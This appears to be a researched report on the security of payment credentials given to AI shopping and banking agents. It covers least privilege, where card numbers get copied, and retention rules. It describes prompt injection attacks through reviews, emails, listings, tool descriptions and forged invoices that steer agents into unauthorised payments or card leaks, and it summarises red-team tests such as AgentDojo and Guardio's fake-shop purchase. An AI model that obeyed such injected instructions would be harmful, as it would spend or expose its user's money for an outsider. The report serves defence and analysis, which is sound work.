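# Payment credentials in AI agent sessions: security risks and least-privilege financial access

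## What an AI agent holds when it pays for something

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment service. Several companies now offer agents that shop, pay bills or move money for their users. To do this, an agent needs a payment credential, which is anything that lets its holder make a payment, such as a card number, a bank login, or the key to a payment service or cryptocurrency wallet. Credentials vary widely in how much the holder can spend, where, and for how long. If an agent makes a mistake or an outsider misleads it, it can spend whatever its credential allows.

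### A card number in a chat

In an ordinary case, a user opens a chat with an agent, pastes in her credit card number, expiry date and security code, and asks it to buy a printer ink cartridge. *AI shopping assistants*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, lists printer ink among the purchases that suit agents well, because the buyer knows exactly what she wants and needs to buy it again. The agent finds the cartridge for $38, orders it and reports back. She leaves the chat open, and that afternoon she asks the same agent to compare hotels and then summarise a long email thread.

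All of this is one session: a continuous run of the agent, from the user's first instruction until the software discards the agent's working state. At each step of the session the model reads its context, which is all the text and images available to it at that moment, including earlier messages and the results of its tools. The model retains nothing by itself from one step to the next, so the surrounding software supplies the context afresh each time. The card number therefore does not go away once the ink is on order. It sits in an early message, and the model reads it again while comparing hotels and again while summarising the email, unless something has removed it in the meantime. (Copies also end up outside the context, which the next section traces.)

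The model acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, for instance "type this string into that field". Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes the next call. Buying the ink might take a dozen calls to search, open the product page, read reviews, use the basket and fill in the checkout form. In the simplest arrangement, the model has to write out the full card number at checkout.

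An agent can pay by card without a language model having to reproduce the card details. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes an experimental system, developed in work led by Mastercard, that pauses to ask the user for card details, checks them, and stores them in program variables. The payment code later fetches them from there. The stated aim was reliability, since language models sometimes invent or garble information. The tests used simulated payments.

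Someone other than the user wrote nearly every page the agent opened while buying the cartridge. One of the reviews could contain a line telling AI assistants to add a gift card to the order and send the code to a certain address. If the agent obeys, it has fallen for prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The email thread it summarises later in the day could contain the same kind of text. The agent doesn't need to pay for anything to summarise email, but the card number is still in its context.

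### How a card payment works

The user pasted three values. The card number, usually sixteen digits, identifies the account, and its leading digits identify the issuer, the bank or firm that provides the card and approves or declines each charge. The issuer can also check the expiry date against its records. The security code, three or four digits printed on the card, is evidence that the buyer has had the physical card. Card industry rules forbid shops from keeping the code after the issuer has approved a payment, and pasting it into a chat creates the kind of record the rule is meant to prevent.

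With those values in its checkout form, the merchant (here the ink shop) starts a payment that runs in stages:

1. **Authorisation.** The merchant sends the card details and the amount, by way of its payment processor and its own bank, to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes the request to the issuer, which checks that the card is valid, that enough credit remains and that the charge does not look fraudulent. An approval, which normally takes seconds, reserves the money without moving it.
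2. **Capture.** The merchant claims the reserved sum, often when it ships the goods, and the money reaches the merchant's bank over the following days. If the merchant never claims it, the reservation lapses.
3. **Refund.** If the sale falls through after capture, the merchant sends the money back as a separate transaction. The cardholder cannot start a refund herself. If the merchant refuses, she has to dispute the charge with the issuer.

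Before approving an online purchase, the issuer may use a scheme called 3-D Secure to ask the cardholder to confirm the payment in a banking app or with a one-time code. Chua and colleagues list this check, along with shops' anti-bot measures, among the controls that hold back payments by agents. The check is an obstacle for people building agents, but it may be the only point at which a human sees the charge before it goes through.

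An ordinary authorisation request gives the issuer the card details, the amount, and the merchant's identity and line of business. It does not include the user's instruction and normally does not list the goods, so a $38 cartridge and a $38 gift card from the same shop look the same to the issuer. The issuer can therefore enforce "no more than $40, at this shop" but not "ink that fits my printer".

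Many payments now use a payment token in place of the card number. The merchant stores and sends only the token, while the network or processor keeps the record that links it to the real card. The issuer usually ties the token to one merchant or device, so a thief who copies it from a merchant's database can do little with it elsewhere. But anyone who can use the token at that merchant can often buy there repeatedly, up to the card's limit. Like an ordinary credit card, the token is a standing credential, which stays valid for many purchases over a long time. An ephemeral credential stops working after one purchase or a short time.

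### Seven things an agent may hold

Pasting in a card number is one of several ways to give an agent access to money. The table describes the usual case for each, but banks, shops and payment services set their own limits, some much tighter than others.

| What the agent has | What the holder can do | Where | Up to what amount | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed card number, with expiry date and security code | Pay online as the cardholder | Any merchant that takes the card | The card's unused credit, or the account balance for a debit card | Until the card expires or the issuer cancels it, often years |
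| Card saved at a shop | Place orders, often to a new address | That shop, including outside sellers on its site | The card's unused credit, unless the shop sets a lower cap | Until the user removes the card or the login ends |
| Logged-in browser | Whatever the user could do on the open accounts: order, change an address, read messages | Every site with a live login | The combined limits of the cards and balances on those sites | Until each login lapses, from minutes to months |
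| Bank login | Read statements, pay bills, send transfers, add new payees | Any account the bank can pay | The balance and any overdraft, within the bank's transfer limits | Until the user changes the password or the bank blocks access |
| Payment API key (a secret string that lets a program use a payment service) | Depends on the key: charge stored cards, issue refunds, send payouts | Through that payment service | The account's balance or the service's limits | Often until someone revokes it |
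| Crypto wallet key | Sign any transfer of the wallet's assets | Any address on the same blockchain | Everything in the wallet | As long as the wallet holds anything; nobody can cancel the key |
| Ephemeral card | Make one purchase, or a few | One merchant or type of merchant, if the issuer enforces that | An amount set in advance | Until the purchase goes through or the time runs out |

An agent using a logged-in browser may never see a password or card number, because the browser proves the user's identity to each site. The agent can still order anything those sites sell. Hiding credentials and limiting spending are therefore separate protections, and a payment setup can provide one without the other.

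A bank login gives comparably broad access, though many banks require a second confirmation for a new payee. No issuer stands between the wallet key and the money, so nobody can decline a suspicious transfer or reverse a mistaken one. People still give such keys to agents. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, as an example of a design where the model directly controls private keys or has delegated authority to sign.

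The same survey sorts financial agents by how much they do without a human. At the lowest level, the agent only gives advice. At the second, it carries out types of transaction that a human has approved beforehand, within strict limits, and a human decides the exceptions. At the third, it transacts broadly within a policy under periodic review, and at the highest, it has only high-level goals and constraints. The user with the empty printer probably places her agent near the bottom of this scale, since she asked for one cartridge. But nothing outside the model keeps it there, because the card in the chat would work equally well for an agent at the top.

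Some payment products now set limits outside the model. The financial technology firms Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate offer companies cards for their agents, with spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies (PYMNTS, *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*, 2026). For consumers, OpenAI unveiled a "Wallet" in November 2026 that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026). A card with such limits allows less than a pasted card number, but it may still be a standing credential if it stays valid from one purchase to the next.

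### How much agents buy

AI agents make few purchases so far. They accounted for less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents that weekend, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend a year earlier, about two thousand times as much.

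Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders in the last days of November as in the 2025 peak season. Forter sells fraud prevention to shops and counts only orders on its own network, and such a large multiple mostly shows how few agent orders there were in 2025. In Forter's data, 80% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through the shop's ordinary pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. In early September, before Meta released its Muse agent, that share was 15%. The rest went through commerce protocols, in which the shop gives the agent a checkout designed for software. An agent that fills in a form needs a payment credential, which could be the user's everyday card, a card already saved at the shop, or a number issued for that purchase.

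### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a rule for this kind of choice in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit they give is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the rule is useful even without an attacker. They add that when someone does misuse a privilege, fewer programs need auditing. The principle is one of eight they set out for shared computer systems, building on five that Saltzer had drawn from Multics, an early multi-user system (*Security Design Principles*, 2012).

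To buy the ink, the agent needs to pay one shop about $40, once, today, but the pasted card lets it pay any merchant that accepts the card, up to the full credit line, for years. The agent keeps that same access while it compares hotels and summarizes email, which require no payment. For agents, least privilege means having only the authority the current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* similarly advises companies that buy through agents to use "scoped payment methods" and keep audit trails.

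Excess authority is especially dangerous in a program that takes requests from more than one party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file of their own to receive the compiler's debugging output. The system directory also held the company's billing records, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

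The compiler had the right to access that file and used it on behalf of a user who did not. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority for someone else. In Hardy's account, the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. He explains why each of the obvious fixes was inadequate. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

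Hardy recommends a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to one particular object. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, and the ticket both identifies the file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to the billing records has no ticket for them, so the trick fails without the compiler having to judge anything.

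An agent with a card acts on the user's instructions, but it also reads text from shops, reviewers and people who send email, and it may follow instructions in that text. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models are "inherently confusable". A database can keep commands separate from stored data so that it never executes the data, whereas a language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. Developers can lower the risk by training models to prioritise the real instructions or by marking which text is data, but he doubts that anything will remove it. Although he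 bases this judgement on how the models work and presents it as a strong likelihood, it is a sensible assumption for anyone deciding what an agent may hold.

The agent is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler. The compiler knew who was asking for what and did what the user requested, but it held authority that it could not label. A language model can also mistake a stranger's text for a request from its user. Telling the agent to use the card only for the user's own purchases resembles Tymshare's repair, because both rely on the deputy to keep its masters apart, and prompt injection attacks that ability. Hardy's ticket carries over to agents better. A card that works once, at the ink shop, for at most $40 comes close to a capability, and a reviewer who takes over the agent gets at most one order of up to $40 from that shop.

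David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. This is easy to follow for the email thread, because the people who write to the user have no right to use her card and the agent doesn't need it. It is harder for shopping, because the agent has to read the shop's pages and pay the shop in the same task. Under a strict reading of the rule, it would lose access to the card when it opened the first product page. Either something other than the model has to make the payment, or the model's credential has to be one that a hostile page could do little harm with.

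## Tracing where a payment credential goes during a session

When a user pastes a card number into a chat, the agent's software may have copied it into several other places by the time the agent places an order, and the user never sees most of them. A thief who finds any of these copies could use the number until the card expires or is cancelled. Anyone who sets up or reviews an agent's access to money therefore needs a list of those places.

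### Five stages from paste to theft

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the danger into a chain of five stages. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for such secrets. Their paper is about API keys, but a card number travels in much the same way.

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's settings. In the ink case, the user pastes in her card details.
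2. Propagation: software duplicates the secret into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger: something sets off disclosure or misuse, either injected text (the subject of the next section) or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. Execution: the credential authorises something its owner did not want, such as an order for a gift card.
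5. Persistence: the credential goes on working outside the agent and the session, so a thief can use it from another computer next month.

If the secret never enters the context or anything else the agent can read, the first two stages disappear and most of the copy sites stay empty. The other three stages remain. If a card is saved at the ink shop, for example, no log contains its number, but malicious instructions in a review can still get the agent to order a gift card, and the card stays saved after the session ends.

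Kenney and colleagues say that keeping the secret away from the agent does not by itself prevent execution or persistence, because the agent can still take any harmful action its access permits. That argument fits execution better than persistence. They also use expert judgement to score eight threats on a scale up to 25. Moving the key out of the agent's reach lowers their score for replay of a long-lived token from 20 to 8, since a token that was never written down is much harder for a thief to replay. The score for an over-privileged connection falls only from 20 to 15.

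### Drawing up the list

A tester can find the copies of a payment credential by following the context through the session and recording which programs receive the text at each step, which write it to disk, and which pass it on. To check the results, the tester can paste in one of the dummy card numbers that payment processors publish for developers, run a trial purchase in the shop's test mode, and then search every database, log and folder for the number.

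The card number is in the conversation history and usually also in an application trace, the record of each model call and tool call that developers keep to diagnose agent failures. When the model fills in a checkout form, it writes the number again as input to a tool, so the tool's operator also receives it. OpenAI's developer guide to data handling, *Your data*, warns that outside tool servers follow their own retention policies.

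Many agents operate a browser by looking at screenshots, and a half-finished payment form usually shows the card number in full. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product it has since withdrawn, said that screenshots stayed in the chat, where authorised staff and service providers could view them for purposes such as investigating abuse. The software took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, so users could safely type in a card number if it was off the screen before they handed control back. The current guide, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation. Even an unsent message can leave a copy, because in one version of the Mac app a screenshot can start uploading before the user presses send, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*.

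Long tasks create further copies. When the context nears its limit, the software may have the model write a summary to continue from, and the model may include card details needed to finish a purchase. An agent may also give part of the task to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context, and the instructions may include the card number or the entire conversation.

Agents that write code can put a card number in a script, and if the script crashes, the error report may print the values it was using. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a user complained that old coding sessions can contain stack traces (records of what a program was doing when it failed), code changes and accidentally included secrets, with no clear way to delete them. Users can delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT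 app, and OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* gives 30 days for permanent removal, with exceptions.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the add-on packages that agents load, defines credential leakage as exposure to any recipient or channel that the package neither declares nor needs for its stated job. This includes accidental exposure, such as a developer logging a key by mistake. The definition is a useful test for each entry on the list. The shop's checkout form is a proper destination for the card number, but a crash report containing the number is a leak even if no outsider opens it.

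The periods in the table come from four pages. *Your data* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* are cited as they stood in November 2026, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (for businesses) date from the middle of that year. The row on memory follows OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. There is no general figure for copies that an application's developer controls.

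| Copy site | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Can the user delete it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation history | The user, the model at every later step, some of the provider's staff, often an employer's administrators | In ChatGPT and Claude, until deletion and then up to 30 days | Yes, usually as a whole chat |
| Provider's logs | Reviewers at the provider | Normally up to 30 days for both companies' APIs; longer for flagged content or legal reasons | Usually not directly |
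| Application trace | The developer and any monitoring service it uses | The developer decides | Only by asking the developer |
| Long-term memory | The user, and the model in later sessions | Until someone removes it; OpenAI may log a deleted memory for up to 30 days more | Yes, but separately from the chat |
| Summary of a full context | The model for the rest of the session, and the developer | As long as the stored session; OpenAI's API keeps nothing from this step if the developer switches storage off | Usually only along with the chat |
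| Sub-agent's context | The sub-agent, its tools, and whoever runs them | Depends on the service that runs it | Only if the application shows it |
| Screenshots | The same people as the chat | In the withdrawn ChatGPT agent, until deletion and then up to 90 days | Yes, along with the chat |
| Tool arguments | The tool's operator, and readers of the history or trace | The operator decides | Only the copy in the history |
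| Generated code | Anyone with access to the workspace | On OpenAI's hosted machines, until the machine expires; on the user's own, until she deletes the file | Yes, if she knows the file exists |
| Error reports | The developer and any crash-reporting service | The developer decides | Rarely |

### What the 30 days leave out

The usual retention period is thirty days, but it often starts only when the user deletes something. If a Claude user lets Anthropic train on her chats, the company may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. A card number still works when it is separated from the user's account, so de-identification helps only if it also removes the number. Anthropic also keeps chats that its automated systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years. Courts can extend the period too. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* concerns a lawsuit in which a court ordered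 the company to keep deleted chats past its usual limit.

How long the data is kept also depends on which API feature the developer chose, which the user can't see. OpenAI keeps data from its conversations feature until the developer deletes it. It keeps ordinary stored responses for at least 30 days, and may hold a cache of numerical values computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours. On business plans, the employer may also make copies, because OpenAI lets companies connect workspace logs to their own legal-search and security-monitoring tools.

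Some business customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. At OpenAI this needs prior approval and does not cover several features, including conversations, agents and files. Anthropic's terms changed twice in one summer, so any list of retention periods needs a date. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from June 9, 2026 the company would keep prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with such agreements, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company had reversed this by September. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without retention until a new system arrived that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account.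 That system moves the copy from Anthropic to the customer, who then has another storage location to list.

### Counting copies of one card number

Suppose a small company built the shopping agent on a model provider's API, and buying the ink takes twelve tool calls. The model runs thirteen times, once to write each call and once to report back. The company's software sends the full context every time, so all thirteen requests contain the pasted number. In the eleventh run, the model writes the number in a tool call to fill in the form, and the tool returns a screenshot of the form that shows the number. The last two requests therefore contain it three times each. In total, the number appears 17 times in the requests and once in the model's replies, and a log of complete requests and replies stores all 18 appearances.

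Counting places gives a smaller figure. After the purchase there are five: the message, the tool call and the screenshot in the history, then the provider's log and the company's trace. (The shop's own copy is the one she meant to make.)

In the afternoon the agent compares hotels in 20 tool calls and summarises the email thread in eight. These tasks add 30 runs, and the number appears three times in each, bringing the total to 108 appearances if nothing shortens the context. The five places become eight if the software also writes a summary that includes the number, gives a copy of the conversation to a sub-agent that looks at hotels, and saves the number to memory.

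That evening she deletes the chat. On terms like those in the table, the three items in the history disappear from view at once and are deleted from the provider's systems within about a month. The provider's log expires on a similar schedule. The company decides how long to keep its trace, the sub-agent's context may or may not be deleted with the chat, and the saved memory stays until she finds and deletes it. To make every copy useless for new purchases, she has to cancel the card.

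### Long sessions and long memories

Each page the agent reads while it has the credential is another chance for text on the page to cause the credential to be misused. If each page independently has probability p of causing misuse, the chance of at least one misuse over n pages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a made-up p of one in a thousand, the risk is about 1% over ten pages and about 9.5% over a hundred. The formula is rough because real pages are not independent and attackers choose which ones to tamper with, but a longer session still gives attackers more opportunities.

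Handing over the card only at checkout helps, but less than one might expect. A hostile review that the agent read earlier is still in the context when the card arrives, and the model processes both from then on. Using a fresh session for the payment, with only the chosen product and the shop's address in it, keeps the review out. Closing that session after the order keeps the card out of the hotel and email tasks.

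Closing a session doesn't remove a card number that the software has already saved where the next session will read it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) uses the term "persistent carrier" for any file or stored state whose content can survive a session and later reach a model. Its examples come from OpenClaw-type personal agents, which can load certain files from their working folder at the start of every session and keep long-term memory between sessions. The software can also write to a carrier unprompted, when it automatically summarizes a session. If an agent saves "card for online orders" and the sixteen digits in its notes, the next session may start with the card number already in context.

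Commercial chat products can also retain sensitive information. OpenAI acknowledges in its memory guide that such information can appear in memory if a user shares it, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. To remove a detail, the user has to delete the chat, the memory, and any file or connected app that contains it. The company's Atlas browser, which can remember the pages a user visits, has filters designed to exclude bank account numbers and financial information, and OpenAI deletes the filtered summaries within seven days (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas*). *ChatGPT Atlas* does not report how often the filters miss something. Attackers can also target memory directly. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got around a safeguard in Claude's web-browsing tool and tricked the model into leaking what it remembered about a user.

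### Card rules and chat logs

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, is the card industry's rulebook for firms that store, process or transmit card data. Banks and card networks enforce it through their contracts. It treats the two main parts of the pasted message differently. A firm with a business reason may store the card number, but must make it unreadable, for instance by encrypting it or cutting it down to a few digits. The ban on keeping the security code after authorisation, by contrast, covers encrypted copies too. (Issuers themselves have an exception.)

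Chat logs make this rule hard to follow because a provider can keep them for 30 days. A code that someone had a legitimate reason to handle before authorisation becomes forbidden data afterwards, but it remains in the log. The system holding the log isn't notified of the authorisation, which only the shop and the banks see. Deleting just the code would mean editing a stored message, but these products generally let users delete only the entire chat. Encrypting the log does not solve the problem either.

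It is harder to say who is breaking the rule. The cardholder isn't breaking it, because the standard places no duties on people using their own cards. A company that collects card numbers so that its agent can shop for customers looks very much like a firm handling card data. The case is less clear for a general chat provider whose user pastes in a card number against its advice.

The PCI Security Standards Council published its *AI Principles* in September 2025, according to Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools*. The council confirms that its rules on stored and transmitted card data apply to AI systems too. It advises firms to keep unsecured card data out of AI datasets and to give an agent card data only when that data is suitably protected. It also wants firms to log what AI systems do, where possible in enough detail "to audit the prompt inputs and reasoning process".

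If a prompt contains a pasted card, a firm that fully follows the logging advice will store data that the rules forbid it to keep. The firm can avoid this by masking the card details before anything records them. Card numbers are fairly easy to mask because they have a known length and a check digit, which a program can use to find them in ordinary text. A three-digit security code has no such pattern, so a filter has to rely on the surrounding words, which is less reliable, and it may also miss a code in a screenshot. The council also suggests giving the agent a payment token or a single-use card number. Whatever its formal status, a number that no longer works is worth very little to a thief who finds it in a log.

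An agent's log is searchable text from the start, and call centres ran into a related problem when they began transcribing recorded phone calls. Payment Savvy points out that transcription makes the calls much easier to search, and that the transcript may be stored in a different place from the recording.

### Leaks on record

Several of the known incidents came from open databases. Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, left 116 gigabytes of live user logs on an unprotected server, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*. Of these incidents, this is the closest to a leaked payment credential, because the logs included authentication tokens that could have let an outsider take over accounts. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files belonging to the AI service 302.ai. More than 144,000 were chat logs containing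 personal information, and nobody has confirmed malicious access (Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026)). In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, including chat transcripts and call recordings with names, addresses and phone numbers.

Kenney and colleagues also describe an incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 the company disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their keys. Kenney and colleagues conclude only that the platform treated stored credentials as possibly exposed, not that anyone took or used all of them. They also note that a model did not disclose them.

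GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, counted 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public code that developers uploaded to GitHub during 2024. Kenney and colleagues cite the figure but warn that it depends on how the detector works and that a detected secret may no longer be live. The count covers public code in general, so it doesn't directly measure leaks from agents.

A test by the security firm Dragos belongs partly in both groups. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports seeding two million prompts with fake secrets, including cloud keys, passwords and web links. The test found breaches at three AI providers and showed that providers ignored zero-retention settings. Each secret went to one provider in one prompt, and Moore controlled the systems where it could be tried, so any attempt to use it showed which provider had leaked it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher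 Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many model providers, later removed three providers.

Dragos is a vendor, but an outsider's use of a secret that existed only in one prompt is harder to dispute than a detector's count. The method also misses any thief who copied a secret and never tried it. None of the incidents here is a documented case of someone copying a card number from an agent's log and charging it. Moore's result makes such a theft easy to believe, because whoever was reading those prompts looked for usable secrets and tried them.

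## How attackers reach the money through the agent

An attacker can copy a card number from a log and use it elsewhere, but doesn't need the number if they can make the agent pay on their behalf.

### Theft and steering

Attackers can therefore reach the money in two ways. In theft, the attacker obtains the credential and uses it elsewhere. In steering, the attacker manipulates the agent into making a payment that benefits the attacker, and the credential never leaves the session.

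An attacker could use a hostile review on the ink shop's site to try to steal the card or steer the agent. To steal the card, the attacker might get the agent to type the number into a form on another site, or to include it in a web address that the attacker's server records. When the attacker then uses the card, the issuer may notice an unfamiliar shop or device. To steer the agent, the attacker might use the gift card trick described earlier, say for $50. That payment comes from the user's own account at a shop she uses, and the agent doesn't reveal the card number.

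A vault, which stores the credential and attaches it to approved requests, stops this kind of theft because the card number is not in the model's context. It does much less to prevent steering, because the model still writes the payment request after reading the hostile review. The request is for $88 to the ink shop, the vault adds the card, and the issuer sees a valid card, a familiar shop and an ordinary amount. The vault and the issuer both work as designed, but the attacker still gets a $50 gift card. Preventing this requires comparing the basket with what the user asked for, or at least refusing any charge over $40.

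An attacker who steers the agent also needs a way to collect the money. A marketplace seller can do so by making a sale, and a fraudster with a bank account can do so through an agent that sends transfers. A card that works only at the ink shop prevents the transfer, but the attacker could still have the agent buy a gift card if the shop sells them.

A steered agent can also give the attacker lasting access. With a bank login, it might add the attacker as a payee, and that entry would remain after the session ends. If the bank emails a confirmation code and the agent can read the inbox, the agent may be able to supply the code.

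### Where hostile text gets in

Prompt injection can arrive in anything the agent reads. An attacker can publish a web page or post a review or forum comment on someone else's site. The injected text may be invisible to a human, for instance because it matches the background colour, but an agent that reads the page's code still receives it. An agent that works from screenshots misses such hidden text but can read an instruction inside an image.

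Product listings are a special case because the seller writes them and profits directly if an agent picks the product. Anyone who knows or guesses an email address can send a message to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and reach every agent that summarises one of them.

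Forged invoices are harder to defend against, because an agent that pays bills is supposed to act on what invoices contain. A forged one can list the attacker's account number for payment without including any instruction aimed at an AI, and an agent that reads it correctly will pay the attacker. Criminals have long defrauded human accounts departments this way.

Attackers can also use the text that comes with tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which each tool has a description for the model to read. Mao and colleagues point out that a misleading description or a compromised directory can send the agent to a malicious tool before the agent's first tool call. That tool may steal a card number by asking for it as an input, or steer the agent by returning a false price. It can also accept a correct payment request and change the recipient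 before passing it on. Training the model to resist injection would not prevent this, because the model's request was correct.

When agents deal with each other, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a seller's agent can put instructions in an offer. Mao and colleagues describe experiments in which an injected message made each agent that received it send a copy onward. They also warn that if an agent records transaction notes, an attacker may be able to plant false information in its long-term memory by sending a small transaction with a carefully written note. The agent may then act on that information several sessions later. On a blockchain, even a token's name can contain hostile text.

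Their survey describes twelve classes of attack that begin in one part of an agent system and do harm in another. Six are relevant to payment credentials. The table's third column gives the number of works the survey lists as direct evidence (a confirmed incident, a proof of concept or an experiment). The last column applies the distinction between theft and steering.

| Class in the survey | What happens | Works with direct evidence | Does hiding the credential stop it? |
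| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-to-transaction | Injected text makes the agent submit a payment | 3 | No |
| Prompt-to-key | Injected text gets past the protection around a signing key | 1 | It stops disclosure of the key, but not misuse if the agent can still request signatures |
| Tool-to-reasoning | False data from a tool leads to a bad decision | 3 | No |
| Tool-to-transaction | A tool changes the payment after the model has decided | 3 | No |
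| Supply-to-integrity | A plug-in with a hidden backdoor alters transactions | 2 | No, though it may keep the plug-in from copying the credential |
| Model-to-authorization | A backdoor planted in the model's training defeats a spending check | 1 | No |

Prompt-to-transaction is close to steering. Prompt-to-key resembles theft less than its name suggests, because it includes forcing a signature from a key without taking the key. Mao and colleagues consider prompt-to-transaction, the two tool classes and supply-to-integrity the most immediate risks, since each uses a public input, a tool or a software component to produce an authorised payment. They regard model-to-authorization as speculative. All four of the most immediate risks can succeed without anyone seeing the credential.

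The counts overstate the evidence, because a single work supports three of the six rows. The survey also focuses on blockchain and API payments and largely omits traditional payment systems. The same attack may cost the victim less on a card, because the issuer can intervene.

### Tests on agents that shop and bank

In a 2025 paper, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues used Reddit posts to lead commercial shopping agents to a malicious site. The agents followed the link from Reddit, a site they had reason to trust, and gave the malicious site the card details they held. The attack required no knowledge of machine learning.

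In *Scamlexity*, from the same year, testers at the security firm Guardio asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs the browser stopped or asked the user to finish the checkout, but in others it filled in the saved address and card and completed the order without asking for confirmation. Both demonstrations show that theft can work, but the products have since changed, and neither demonstration measures how often it works now.

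Guardio's test also exposes a weakness in hiding the card number from the model. A browser can fill in a saved card without the model writing out the number, but the form in the test belonged to a fake shop, so a criminal would have received the number anyway. Saved cards have to work at shops the user has never visited, so unless someone adds a restriction, they aren't tied to particular sites the way saved passwords normally are.

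*AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, provides earlier laboratory evidence on steering. It tests agents on 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, one of which is a bank account. The banking part combines 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, with nine attacker goals, such as sending money to an outside account, making 144 of the benchmark's 629 test cases. The agent pays through a tool and never needs a bank password, so an attack can move money without exposing a credential. The strongest attack succeeded against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, in roughly half of all cases when the model had no extra defences, though those figures are now out of date. Mao and colleagues note that general benchmarks like this one leave out several attacks specific to finance.

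A more recent paper, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026), built and tested a shopping agent on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed records of what the user approved. The working system had four agents: one for the shopper, one for the merchant, one to process the payment and one to look after users' stored details. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, and all the data was synthetic. In every trial the user wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use.

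The researchers first ran ten trials with honest listings, and the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. They then put instructions in one product's description, as a dishonest seller could, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking plainly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the cause is less clear in any single trial, but the contrast with the honest listings is still clear. One answer to the shopper also included fragments of the planted instructions.

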